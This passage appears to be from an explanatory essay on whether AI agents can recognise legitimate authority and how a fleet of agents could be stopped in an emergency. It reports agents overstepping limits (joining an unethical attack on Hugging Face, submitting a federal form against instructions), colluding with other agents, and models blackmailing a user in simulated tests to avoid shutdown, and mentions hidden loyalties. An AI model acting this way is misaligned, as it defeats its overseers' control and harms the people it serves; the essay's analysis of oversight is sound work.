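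An agent would first have to know what had happened, but it sees little besides the text it is given. A forged court order can look identical to a lawful one. If two factions each claimed to be the government, the agent would be in the same position as Singh's officers, except that it couldn't telephone a colleague. Anthropic bases its authority over Claude on current laws and norms, which suggests that a lawful transfer of control could be legitimate, but the constitution doesn't spell out how Claude should recognise one. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, and specialised versions may follow other rules. Published rules wouldn't reveal a model's secret loyalty, and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it to ignore the rules.

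Agents also break rules they understand. METR found that the agents attacking Hugging Face often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the others. One of Anthropic's agents submitted a federal form despite instructions not to, according to TGCOM24. In simulated tests, models from several developers have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down, for example by blackmailing a user, though Anthropic stresses that these were not real incidents. A centre that may have to stop a fleet in an emergency therefore needs a method that works without the agents' cooperation, such as closing accounts, cancelling credentials or cutting the power. It also needs the fleet's owner to know which machines to cut off.
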